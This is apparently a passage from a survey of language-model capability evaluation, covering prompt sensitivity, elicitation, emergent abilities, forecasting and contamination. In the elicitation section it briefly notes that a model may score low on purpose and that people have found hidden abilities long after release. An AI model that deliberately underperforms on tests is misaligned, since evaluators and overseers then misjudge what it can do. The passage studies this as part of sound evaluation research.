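However, the marking method can cause much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven instruction-tuned models twelve versions of each prompt. When they scored Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a science test, by the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they let the model write its answers and had another language model mark them for meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Neither method suits every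 task, since reading probabilities was fairer in Hu and Levy's tests of grammar but made a capable model look erratic here.

A new wording can change which questions a model gets right even when its average score stays about the same. When people marked the replies in Hua and colleagues' study, the twelve prompts led to the same verdict on 73% of questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. Sadrieh found a similar pattern in four open models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual questions came from the combination of a particular wording with a particular question, and on some tasks, including Word in Context, the share was over 70%. Few wordings were best or worst throughout.

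This matters less for solvability, which depends on the total, than for claims about single problems. But wording can still decide the result when a score is near the threshold. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, concludes that later models don't need examples to be written as carefully but remain sensitive to phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested models by having them pick 20 genes from the same data using two similar prompts. For some models the two lists had little in common, although each prompt gave nearly the same list every time, so repeating one prompt would not have revealed the problem.

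The leading models of late 2026 are probably less sensitive than the ones Hua and colleagues and Sadrieh tested, which were well behind them. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* suggests that some of the sensitivity has moved to the setup around the model. In an agent, a program called a harness writes the prompts and calls the tools, as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, so an agent may fail a test because of its harness.

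### What a failed test shows

A low score supports the claim that a model can't do a task only if the researchers made an adequate attempt to bring the ability out. Suppose that a test would reveal an ability with probability e if the model had it, and that a model without the ability always fails. If the probability that the model had it was q before the test, then after a failure it is

q(1 − e) / (q(1 − e) + 1 − q)

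If the probability that a model has an ability starts at 50%, failing a test with e = 0.2 lowers it only to 44%, while failing one with e = 0.95 lowers it to about 5%. It reaches zero only if the test is certain to reveal the ability.

Nobody knows e exactly, but evaluators can look for signs that it is high. They can try the same methods on abilities the model is known to have and count how many the methods detect. They can read the failed answers to see whether the model misunderstood the question or lost track of its reasoning. They can also check whether scores are still rising as they add prompts, tools or reasoning time, which would suggest that the model can do more than the tests have shown.

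Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to find out what a model can do. One is to write prompts and supporting software for a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The other is to train the model on the particular task, which takes more work because each ability needs its own training. Evaluators who want to learn what people could get out of a model also have to compare their own skills and effort with those of the people who might use it.

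A finite search still can't prove that an ability is absent. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Testing a few hundred of them helps only if the untried prompts would give similar results, which isn't always true. Seven of Kojima and colleagues' phrases were misleading or irrelevant, and none scored above 18.8%. A researcher who had tried only those seven wouldn't have known that another phrase gave 78.7%. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have sometimes brought out a model's hidden abilities long after its release. A model may also score low on purpose.

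A mathematical proof can establish a limit on what models can do, which no amount of searching could, but the limit holds only under the conditions the proof assumes. For example, the theoretical results on models that answer at once don't apply when a model can write out its working.

### When help becomes teaching

An obvious objection to this view is that a model can pass any test with enough help, since a prompt could even contain the answers. Lu and colleagues make a milder version of it, arguing that worked examples act as training. Defenders of the view therefore need a way to tell whether a prompt revealed an ability the model already had or supplied it.

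It helps to compare prompts that contain different amounts of relevant information. The table gives Kojima and colleagues' percentage scores for such prompts on two tests.

| Prompt | AQUA-RAT | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 22.4 | 17.7 |
| Reasoned examples from a common-sense test | 31.9 | 27.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 33.5 | 78.7 |
| Reasoned examples of mathematical problems | 39.0 | 88.2 |

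The prompt "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do the arithmetic behind most of its gain on MultiArith. Kojima and colleagues chose the phrase from 16 candidates, but that choice conveys at most four bits of information, far too little to encode the answers to hundreds of problems. Most of the improvement on AQUA-RAT came from examples about common sense, which can't have taught the model algebra. The further gain from mathematical examples is ambiguous, because they could have taught the model a method or just shown it more clearly what to do.

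Another check is to give the same help to a model that probably lacks the ability. If the help supplies the ability, it should work for that model too. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did little for small models, and Park and colleagues' interventions did little before about 6,000 training steps. In both cases, the help seems to have depended on something the model had already learned.

Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, offers a way to measure help, although for a different purpose, which is to value what people contribute to work done with AI. For a model that answers without thinking first, the value of a prompt p for a particular output z is

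log₂(P(z given p) / P(z))

If a model produces a certain proof once in 1,024 attempts without a hint and half the time with it, the hint is worth nine bits. For models that reason before they answer, Pass lets the model without the hint reason for longer and counts the extra computation. If a hint is worth b bits, producing the output without it typically takes 2ᵇ times as many tokens. A model could therefore manage without a three-bit hint by using eight times as many tokens, but it would practically never find what a 60-bit hint supplies. On this measure, revealing an ability and teaching one differ in degree, and drawing a boundary between them requires choosing how much computation to allow.

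Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, do something similar for help that comes through training. They record how badly the model predicts each example just before training on it, and subtract the average error of the finished model on new examples. The sum of these differences is the amount of useful information the model absorbed:

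(ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the error on example i, in bits, and L is the finished model's average error. Suppose that the error is four bits on the first example and one bit on every later one. The model has absorbed three bits, which may be enough to tell it which of its existing skills to use. If the error instead falls evenly from four bits to one over 1,000 examples, the model has absorbed about 1,500 bits and has probably learned something new.

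Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?" to show how little a model may need to do a task correctly. The right reply could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on the task, and one example can settle which. They also warn that a model learns the answer format early in training, so researchers should measure the error on the answer alone, or they may mistake learning to write "The answer is" for learning to find the answer. The result also depends on the training method, and the paper illustrates the idea with simplified cases rather than tests on real models.

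*Bits That Count*, which applies the same measure to real models, reports that a few bits from a single example can often be enough to reach a large part of a model's best performance when the model already has the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap it studied. That few parameters can't store much of a new skill, so the original models probably already had most of what the tasks required, even where their zero-shot scores did not show it.

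## Whether abilities appear suddenly with scale

A count of solved tasks makes progress look sudden, because a task adds nothing to the count until a model beats chance. The graphs used to support claims of emergent abilities also show sudden jumps. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers, and that the models were improving steadily.

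### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Suppose the right answer to a question is ten tokens long and only an exact match earns credit. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
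| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

If a model's errors on a ten-token answer are independent, raising its per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three errors per answer on average but raises the exact-match score by only 11 percentage points. Going from 0.8 to 0.95 removes half as many errors and raises the score by 49 points. The ability therefore seems to appear suddenly when measured by exact matches, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily.

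Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to model size through the loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text. They assume that a model with N parameters has a loss per token of (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative, so the loss falls smoothly as N grows. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right token. The probability of getting an answer of L tokens exactly right is therefore about

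exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

This formula gives a smooth curve, but the longer the answer, the longer the score stays near zero before it climbs. The formula treats errors as independent, which the researchers acknowledge is false. For example, a model that forgets to carry a one may get several digits wrong together.

Small tests make the rise look sharper. A model with a 0.001 chance of an exact match on each question will usually score zero on a 100-question test, which hides both its small ability and any improvement over a still smaller model.

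Multiple-choice accuracy is also all or nothing, since a question earns no credit until the model gives the right option the highest probability. This explains a jump on one question better than a jump on a whole test. If different questions flip from wrong to right at different model sizes, the average over thousands of questions still rises gradually. A sharp rise in the average requires many questions to flip at about the same size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

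### Tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden gains in ability depend on how answers are scored. They had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When only exact matches counted as correct, the larger models seemed to gain the ability suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, removed or changed to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with scale. When they tested the models on more questions, even the smallest model's exact-match score was above chance.

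They next looked at which scoring rules produced the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules, at most five showed signs of emergence. In Jason Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two rules. If most tasks do, most emergent abilities will appear under them whatever the cause.

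Rescoring the same model is better evidence. When the researchers took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped and scored them by the Brier score instead, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score sums the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and the ideal probability, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others.

Finally, the researchers deliberately created apparent jumps in ability in models that process images, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and reconstruct pictures made steadily smaller errors as their size increased. When the researchers counted only the pictures whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. Models that classify handwritten characters showed a similar pattern when they got credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly.

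These experiments show that the scoring method can produce a jump, and probably did in GPT-3's arithmetic. Scoring may not explain every other jump, and Schaeffer and colleagues state that large models may still have emergent abilities.

### Why wrong options make scores hard to predict

If models' underlying abilities improve steadily with scale, a developer might hope to predict a large model's test score from smaller models. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) investigates why such prediction is hard even for multiple-choice tests, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

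Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. The model answers correctly if the other three have 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them has 0.5. So even a perfect forecast of the right option's probability would not be enough to predict whether the model answers correctly.

The researchers measured how closely each question's score followed training compute within a family of models. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the probability of the right answer by the total for all the listed options, so that the wrong options also affected the score, 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

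Larger models tend to give more probability to the right answer, but also to the wrong options, perhaps because they get better at recognising plausible answers. Among cases with the same probability on the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. These variations don't cancel out over a whole test, because each one matters only if a wrong option's probability comes close to that of the right answer.

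Switching to the Brier score hardly helped, since it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options. This weakens the earlier paper's suggestion that continuous scores are probably better for forecasting. A forecaster would have to predict those probabilities for every question, and the researchers leave open whether this is possible.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely, so even gradual progress can be hard to predict.

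### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the scoring explanation did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. In their survey, Berti and colleagues conclude that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but leave others.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known counterexample. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and used twelve datasets to test copies saved during training. On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and GSM8K in both languages), every model stayed at chance until its loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically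 gives the actual next token a probability of about 11%.

The threshold was the same for all three sizes. A small model trained long enough to reach a given loss scored about as well as a large one that reached it sooner. Du and colleagues therefore propose defining emergent abilities by loss instead of size.

They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous measures. The probability the models gave to the right option also stayed at about 25% until the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, because the models became less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding right ones. At the threshold, their score was still no better than 0.75, which is what a guesser gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A smooth Brier curve, like LaMDA's in the 2023 paper, is therefore weak evidence of steady progress unless the score is already better than a guesser's.

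The continuous measures covered only two of the four tests. GSM8K still required an exact answer, so scoring could explain its threshold. All four tests also used worked examples, so the threshold might mark when models learn to use examples or answer in the right format, rather than when they learn the subject. However, RACE, a reading test that also has multiple-choice questions and worked examples, improved from the start, which counts against this explanation. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tests are harder.

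Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many models of each size instead of one, varying only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models succeeding and others mostly failing. The two groups remained when the researchers scored each model on a continuous measure, its largest error on any single token, instead of exact matches.

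The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Suppose a training run has a 10% chance of learning a task at one size, 40% at the next, 70% at the next and 95% at the largest. A researcher who trains one model of each size will probably see a sudden jump, at a size that depends on luck, while one who trains hundreds will see a gradual rise. Both can be right, because each model either learns the task or doesn't, while the probability of learning it changes smoothly. Zhao and colleagues also found a real minimum size, since no model with a single layer learned to add the longer numbers, however wide the layer was.

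Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers took a finished model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and randomly reset part of its last layers. They did this 80 times and trained each copy further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near 0% and others scored 25% (chance level) or more. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored about chance or better every time. The copies near 0% had not answered in the required format, so the jump was mostly in learning to take a multiple-choice test and is poor evidence that knowledge of the subjects arrives suddenly.

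In the experiment, loss on ordinary training text formed a single group across seeds, but MMLU results formed two groups. Models near a loss threshold can therefore have similar loss but differ in whether they have an ability.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of models when abilities appeared. They used ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose abruptly between two saved copies of a model, usually 1,000 training steps apart. All the runs with 160 million parameters or more learned the repetition task, but some smaller ones never did.

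The model's attention heads began drawing on different earlier words at the same time as the rise. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the model saved just before the jump, that model showed most of the improvement. The earlier model was evidently missing mainly these patterns.

This is the clearest evidence that something in a model can change quickly, because the researchers measured a probability and found the cause. But they measured it on single prompts, partly because different prompts improve at slightly different times. A benchmark that needs hundreds of such skills could still improve smoothly as models acquire them one by one.

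### Whether a jump in usable answers is enough

Another reply accepts the scoring explanation but holds that the jumps still matter. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that in many practical settings, the outcome people care about is itself all or nothing. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit doesn't reach the right account. If a new model gets 60% of such tasks exactly right and its predecessor got almost none, its users have gained an ability suddenly, even if the average number of wrong tokens fell gradually.

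This reply is convincing about usefulness and harm, since software that breaks into a network, for example, is dangerous only once it works. But the reply doesn't show that the jump was unpredictable, which was the main worry in Wei and colleagues' paper. If the number of errors falls steadily, a developer who tracks it can see the jump coming. In practice, this depends on finding a measure that changes while the test score is still at chance.

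### Predicting when a task will become solvable

Snell and colleagues found one by training models on the task itself. They began with saved copies of OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion parameters, whose scores were at or near chance even with worked examples in the prompt. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune each saved copy on the task, several times, with different amounts of data.
2. For each amount of data, find the loss at which the fine-tuned models begin to beat chance. More data moves this point towards weaker models.
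3. Fit a curve to the movement. The researchers used E = k × (log D)^a + C, where E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, D is the number of training examples, and k, a and C are fitted to the results.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt. The value of E there is the predicted loss at which a model will leave chance without fine-tuning.

They checked the predictions against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which did score above chance. On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They also measured how early the method worked by leaving out the stronger saved copies. It could predict the change using models trained with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (a grammar test) and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

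In a further forecast, the researchers estimated that LLaMA 2 would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems, at a loss about 0.15 lower than that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They translated this into a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in the loss could more than double the predicted size. Nobody could check the forecast because no larger model trained on the same data existed.

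In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make the test easier instead of training the model. They give small models part of the solution to each problem and gradually reduce the help. Of the three kinds of hint they tried, one shows the beginning of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. The third puts the solution in a stronger model's prompt and adds that model's token scores to the small model's before the small model picks each token.

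The researchers test each small model at many levels of help and fit a single S-shaped curve to all the results:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

where C is the logarithm of the model's compute or size, H is the amount of help, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A and B are the curve's upper and lower limits, and F is a floor that lets the score stay flat before it rises. The researchers fit F, A, B and the three β values to the data. To forecast a large model's score on the original test, they enter its size and set H to zero. This works if extra help and extra size have similar effects, so that a small model with a hint can stand in for a larger one without.

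The researchers tested the method on Delphi, a series of open models built for such studies. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 1,000 times as many. The model scored 25.9%, and the forecast with the third kind of hint was within 3 points. A curve fitted to the same small models' ordinary scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

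They averaged several training runs at almost every size. With only one run at each, the average error of their Delphi forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2, as one would expect if luck affects when a model learns a task. Their main comparisons also leave out cases in which every model in a family scored zero. Including those cases would help check for false alarms, where the method predicts an ability that does not appear. The method also needs correct worked solutions, which may not exist for the hardest problems.

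Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use worked solutions differently. They give the model being tested a solution by an expert or a strong model, rather than asking it to solve the problem, and record how well it predicts each token. For example, they record whether the actual token was among the model's top five predictions and how uncertain the model was. They average these records over the last 1,000 tokens, giving more weight to some tokens, such as rare ones. Combining ten kinds of record with eight ways of weighting them produces 80 measures.

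The reasoning is that a final answer is either right or wrong, while a solution contains hundreds of small decisions, and a model that can't yet solve the problem may already predict many of them. The measures changed smoothly during training. Patel and colleagues extended these trends to predict accuracy at up to 18 times as much compute, with about half the error of existing methods. They also combined the measures to rank 18 models on tests that weren't used to choose the combination. This ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual results, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on ordinary web text.

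Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied how small the models used in a forecast can be. Earlier researchers had found models with under 100 million parameters unreliable for forecasting. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, trying many combinations of training settings such as the learning rate. They kept the best result at each size, fitted a curve relating loss to model size and data, and tested it on models with up to 268 million parameters. They found no usable trend with four or 16 combinations at each size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one with 256.

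Their forecast extends to a model about eight times the size of the largest one fitted, and it predicts loss, not task scores. To connect loss to task scores, they rely on evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss. Someone who already knew the loss at which performance on a task rises above chance could use the forecast to predict whether a larger model would reach it. However, small errors grow as the curve is extended, and the researchers advise caution about exact predictions.

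Researchers can also forecast an ability from changes inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tracked internal changes that precede an ability in small models and used them to predict when it would appear in each training run. He also built 33 runs in which the ability could not develop. In the ten of these that used one artificial language, the simplest sign gave a false alarm every time, while a stricter combination of signs gave none. The method works only for abilities whose internal mechanism researchers already know.

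### What a score at chance tells about the next model

Two models can both score at chance on a test even though their next versions will score very differently. Suppose that each gets no answers right on a test of 100 ten-token answers, but one gets 20% of tokens right and the other 60%. If token accuracy rises by 20 percentage points in the next version of each, the first will get about 0.01% of answers exactly right and the second about 11%. Only the token scores distinguished the original models.

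In Wei and colleagues' count of BIG-Bench tasks, the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models were near chance on 87, and PaLM did better than chance on 42 of those (48%). PaLM used about eight times GPT-3's compute and perhaps better data, so the same rate might not hold for every larger model. But it suggests that someone who knew only that models performed at chance on a task in 2021 should have given the next big model about a 50% probability of doing it. For a dangerous ability, that probability is far too high for a failed test to be reassuring about the next model. A developer would do better to fine-tune the current model on the task or give it hints, and see how much help it needs.

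An experiment could settle whether a particular jump is more than an effect of scoring. Researchers would train many models at each of several closely spaced sizes, using the same data but different seeds. They would choose a continuous measure in advance, such as the probability of the right answer, and compare the results with chance. They would separately test whether each model can follow the answer format. If scoring explains the jump, the results at each size should form a single group, with scores rising steadily as size increases. If models acquire the ability suddenly, the results near the threshold should split into two groups with few models in between, even among models that follow the format equally well.

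Zhao and colleagues ran much of this experiment on small models and found that they fell into two groups, but on MMLU the split was largely due to format. Repeating the experiment for an ability such as mathematical reasoning, at the sizes where Wei and colleagues saw jumps, would mean training dozens of models with tens of billions of parameters each. Training a few hundred models at the smallest size that ever learns the task would take less compute, and the two explanations already imply different results at that size.

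## Whether models succeed through the ability a task is meant to test

Students can pass a multiple-choice history exam without knowing much history if the wrong options are badly written, if they have seen the questions before, or if they have practised on hundreds of similar exams. Language models can beat chance in the same ways. These advantages matter more for task solvability than for most measures, because a model only has to do slightly better than guessing. On a four-option test with 1,000 questions, it needs a score of 27.4%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

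### Answering without the question

BERT-large beat chance on Social IQA from the answer options alone, but only after training on more than 33,000 questions. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested whether language models can do something similar from a prompt. They removed the questions from three four-option tests (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag) and gave four open models only the options, preceded by 5 to 25 examples in the same form. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, LLaMA-2 70B scored 58.5%, about 33 points above that baseline.

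In HellaSwag, people wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away. Models can also find clues by comparing the options, for example when one is an even number and the other three are odd. Models scored higher on MMLU and ARC when they saw all four options together than when they saw one at a time and were asked whether it was correct, which suggests that they were making such comparisons.

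Balepur and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the answers. They restored the questions but made all four options identical, left them blank or removed them, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Scores stayed close to the baseline. This suggests the models had not memorised the answer letters, though they could still have remembered the wording of the answers.

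Some of the models' success without seeing the questions involved knowledge of the subject. The researchers had LLaMA-2 guess the missing ARC question from the options and then answer its own question. In 43 cases, it chose the right option and its question had an answer among the options. Its question meant the same as the original in 42% of these cases. A model that can do this is using more than the style of the options, though it is not taking the test as intended.

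Harder tests have not removed the problem. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not trained on. The table's last column gives the chance-corrected score.

| Test | Chance (%) | Accuracy from options alone (%) | Chance-corrected |
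|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 0.34 |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50 | 83 | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 0.83 |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, which makes guessing harder. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the added wrong options, and the trained model could more easily tell these from the right ones. Without that training, Qwen3-4B still scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the options, more than twice the score expected from guessing.

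These experiments show that the random baseline is too low for a claim about knowledge, since a model could count as solving MMLU without reading a single question. They don't show that models ignore the question when they have it. The 39% is far below the scores of over 90% that leading models had reached on MMLU by early 2025. Shortcuts of this kind could therefore plausibly explain a score slightly above chance, but they are unlikely to explain one near the top.

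Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options from multiple-choice questions. In their method, answer matching, the model answers in its own words and a second model judges whether the answer matches a reference answer. They tested this on difficult mathematics problems for which a program can reliably check free answers, and measured agreement with that program by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Multiple-choice marking scored 0.26, mostly because it gave the model credit for problems it got wrong when it had to produce the answer. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with a matching model of 1.7 billion parameters.

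On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20% when models had to write their own answers, and the ranking of some models changed. The best model tested scored 60%. These results cover only the 126 questions that had a single correct answer and that human graders considered specific enough to answer without options. This filter removed more than half of the questions across GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so researchers can't simply convert every old test. Humanity's Last Exam already uses answer matching for its written answers.

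### Test questions in the training data

A model's training data may also contain the test's questions or answers, which researchers call contamination. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this happens. Developers collect web pages that include a published test. Test makers build questions from material that was already public, such as Wikipedia. Companies may also store the questions that researchers send to their models and train later models on them.

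A little contamination can make a task count as solved. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share m of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest. Its expected score is 25% + 75% × m. If it remembers 32 answers on a 1,000-question test, m is 3.2% and its expected score is 27.4%. For an expected score of 90%, it would have to remember about 87% of the answers.

Developers can look for contamination by searching their training data for long passages that also appear in the test. This misses paraphrased questions, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out, and it also misses new datasets derived from the test. More thorough checks also compare meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Near-duplicates can be common even in small datasets.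 *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) cites a finding that about 30% of test items in three popular question-answering benchmarks had near-duplicates in the training data.

Outside researchers usually can't search a model's training data, so they look for signs of memorization in its behavior. They can give the model a dataset's name and the beginning of a question, and see whether it continues in the original words. They can check whether a passage contains unusually few words to which the model assigns a low probability. They can also test whether the model assigns the questions a higher probability in their published order than in another order, which would suggest that it was trained on the published file. Zhang and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model not to reveal its training data, and that some of these methods work only if the text appeared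 in that data often enough.

New questions provide a more direct test. OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and stated that there was no contamination. According to Zhang and colleagues, later checks found that GPT-4 solved all ten problems in a set from before 2021 and none in a more recent set. Ten problems is a small sample and the newer ones may have been harder, but a fall from 100% to 0% is hard to explain unless GPT-4 had memorised answers to the older problems. Zhang and colleagues also cite a finding by Transluce, a research organisation, that Claude 3.5 solved some broken hacking exercises by giving memorised answers. Because the exercises were broken, these successes are strong evidence that the model did not work out the answers.

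Newly published questions are new only to models trained before they appeared. Questions kept private, like most of FrontierMath, stay unseen for longer, but outsiders have to trust the organisation that runs the test. Some test makers put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can filter the files out of training data, but copies of the questions often circulate without the string.

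Zhang and colleagues think developers should report the overlap between training and test data alongside their scores, much as statisticians report confidence intervals. They examined the main models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. Only nine had enough public information to judge the overlap. Four of these had open training data, and five, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, had a published overlap analysis. The other 21 included Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The standard was lenient, since the researchers did not assess the quality of developers' methods for measuring overlap.

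### Practice on the same kind of task

Developers can also train a model on questions like those in the test without including the test itself. Since late 2023, they have increasingly added instructions to their pretraining data, rewritten some of it as questions and answers, or chosen data by how much it improves benchmark scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that this makes comparisons between models misleading, though they do not consider it cheating. They propose giving every model the same task-specific training before testing it.

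They collected 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and described their accuracy A on a test with

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores leave chance, r is the chance score, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The number θ is then the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

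The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics examples before testing it on GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a percentage point on each test, which is not statistically significant. Most of the improvement from fine-tuning was in the older models, some of which rose from chance to well above it. The researchers also fine-tuned only the older models and compared them with copies that had not had this training. The fine-tuned models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, close to the original gaps between newer and older models.

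Fine-tuning removed the difference between old and new models, but not the difference between small and large ones. Models with more pretraining compute still scored higher afterwards, and the equation fitted the scores more closely than before.

To test whether newer models had practised multiple choice or memorised the answers, the researchers changed the format of two other tests, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. In the usual format, the options aren't listed, and the model's answer is the one it gives the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant advantage in that format. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as in MMLU, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised answers should have given them some advantage in both formats, so they were apparently just better at multiple choice. Similarly, their lead on MMLU disappeared when the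 researchers stopped listing the options.

Training models for a task can change which ones count as solving it. The Pythia models scored no better than chance on MMLU, while Qwen 1.5, whose pretraining data included instructions, seemed far superior. After Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 received equal training for the task, their scores followed similar trends.

Practice questions also change when an ability seems to emerge. The older models began to beat chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² training operations. After 64,000 practice questions, they did so at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times less compute. This suggests that the apparent jump in knowledge was at least partly an improvement in taking multiple-choice tests. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy did not remove the sharp rise on MMLU, which agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that the choice of score doesn't explain the rise.

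The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because 600,000 mathematics examples could teach a model mathematics as well as the format of the questions. Practice could reproduce the newer models' advantage, but this doesn't show that the advantage was superficial. The models are also old by late-2026 standards. Outsiders usually can't give the leading closed models equal practice, so unequal practice remains a possible explanation whenever one developer's model solves a few more tasks than another's.

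### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

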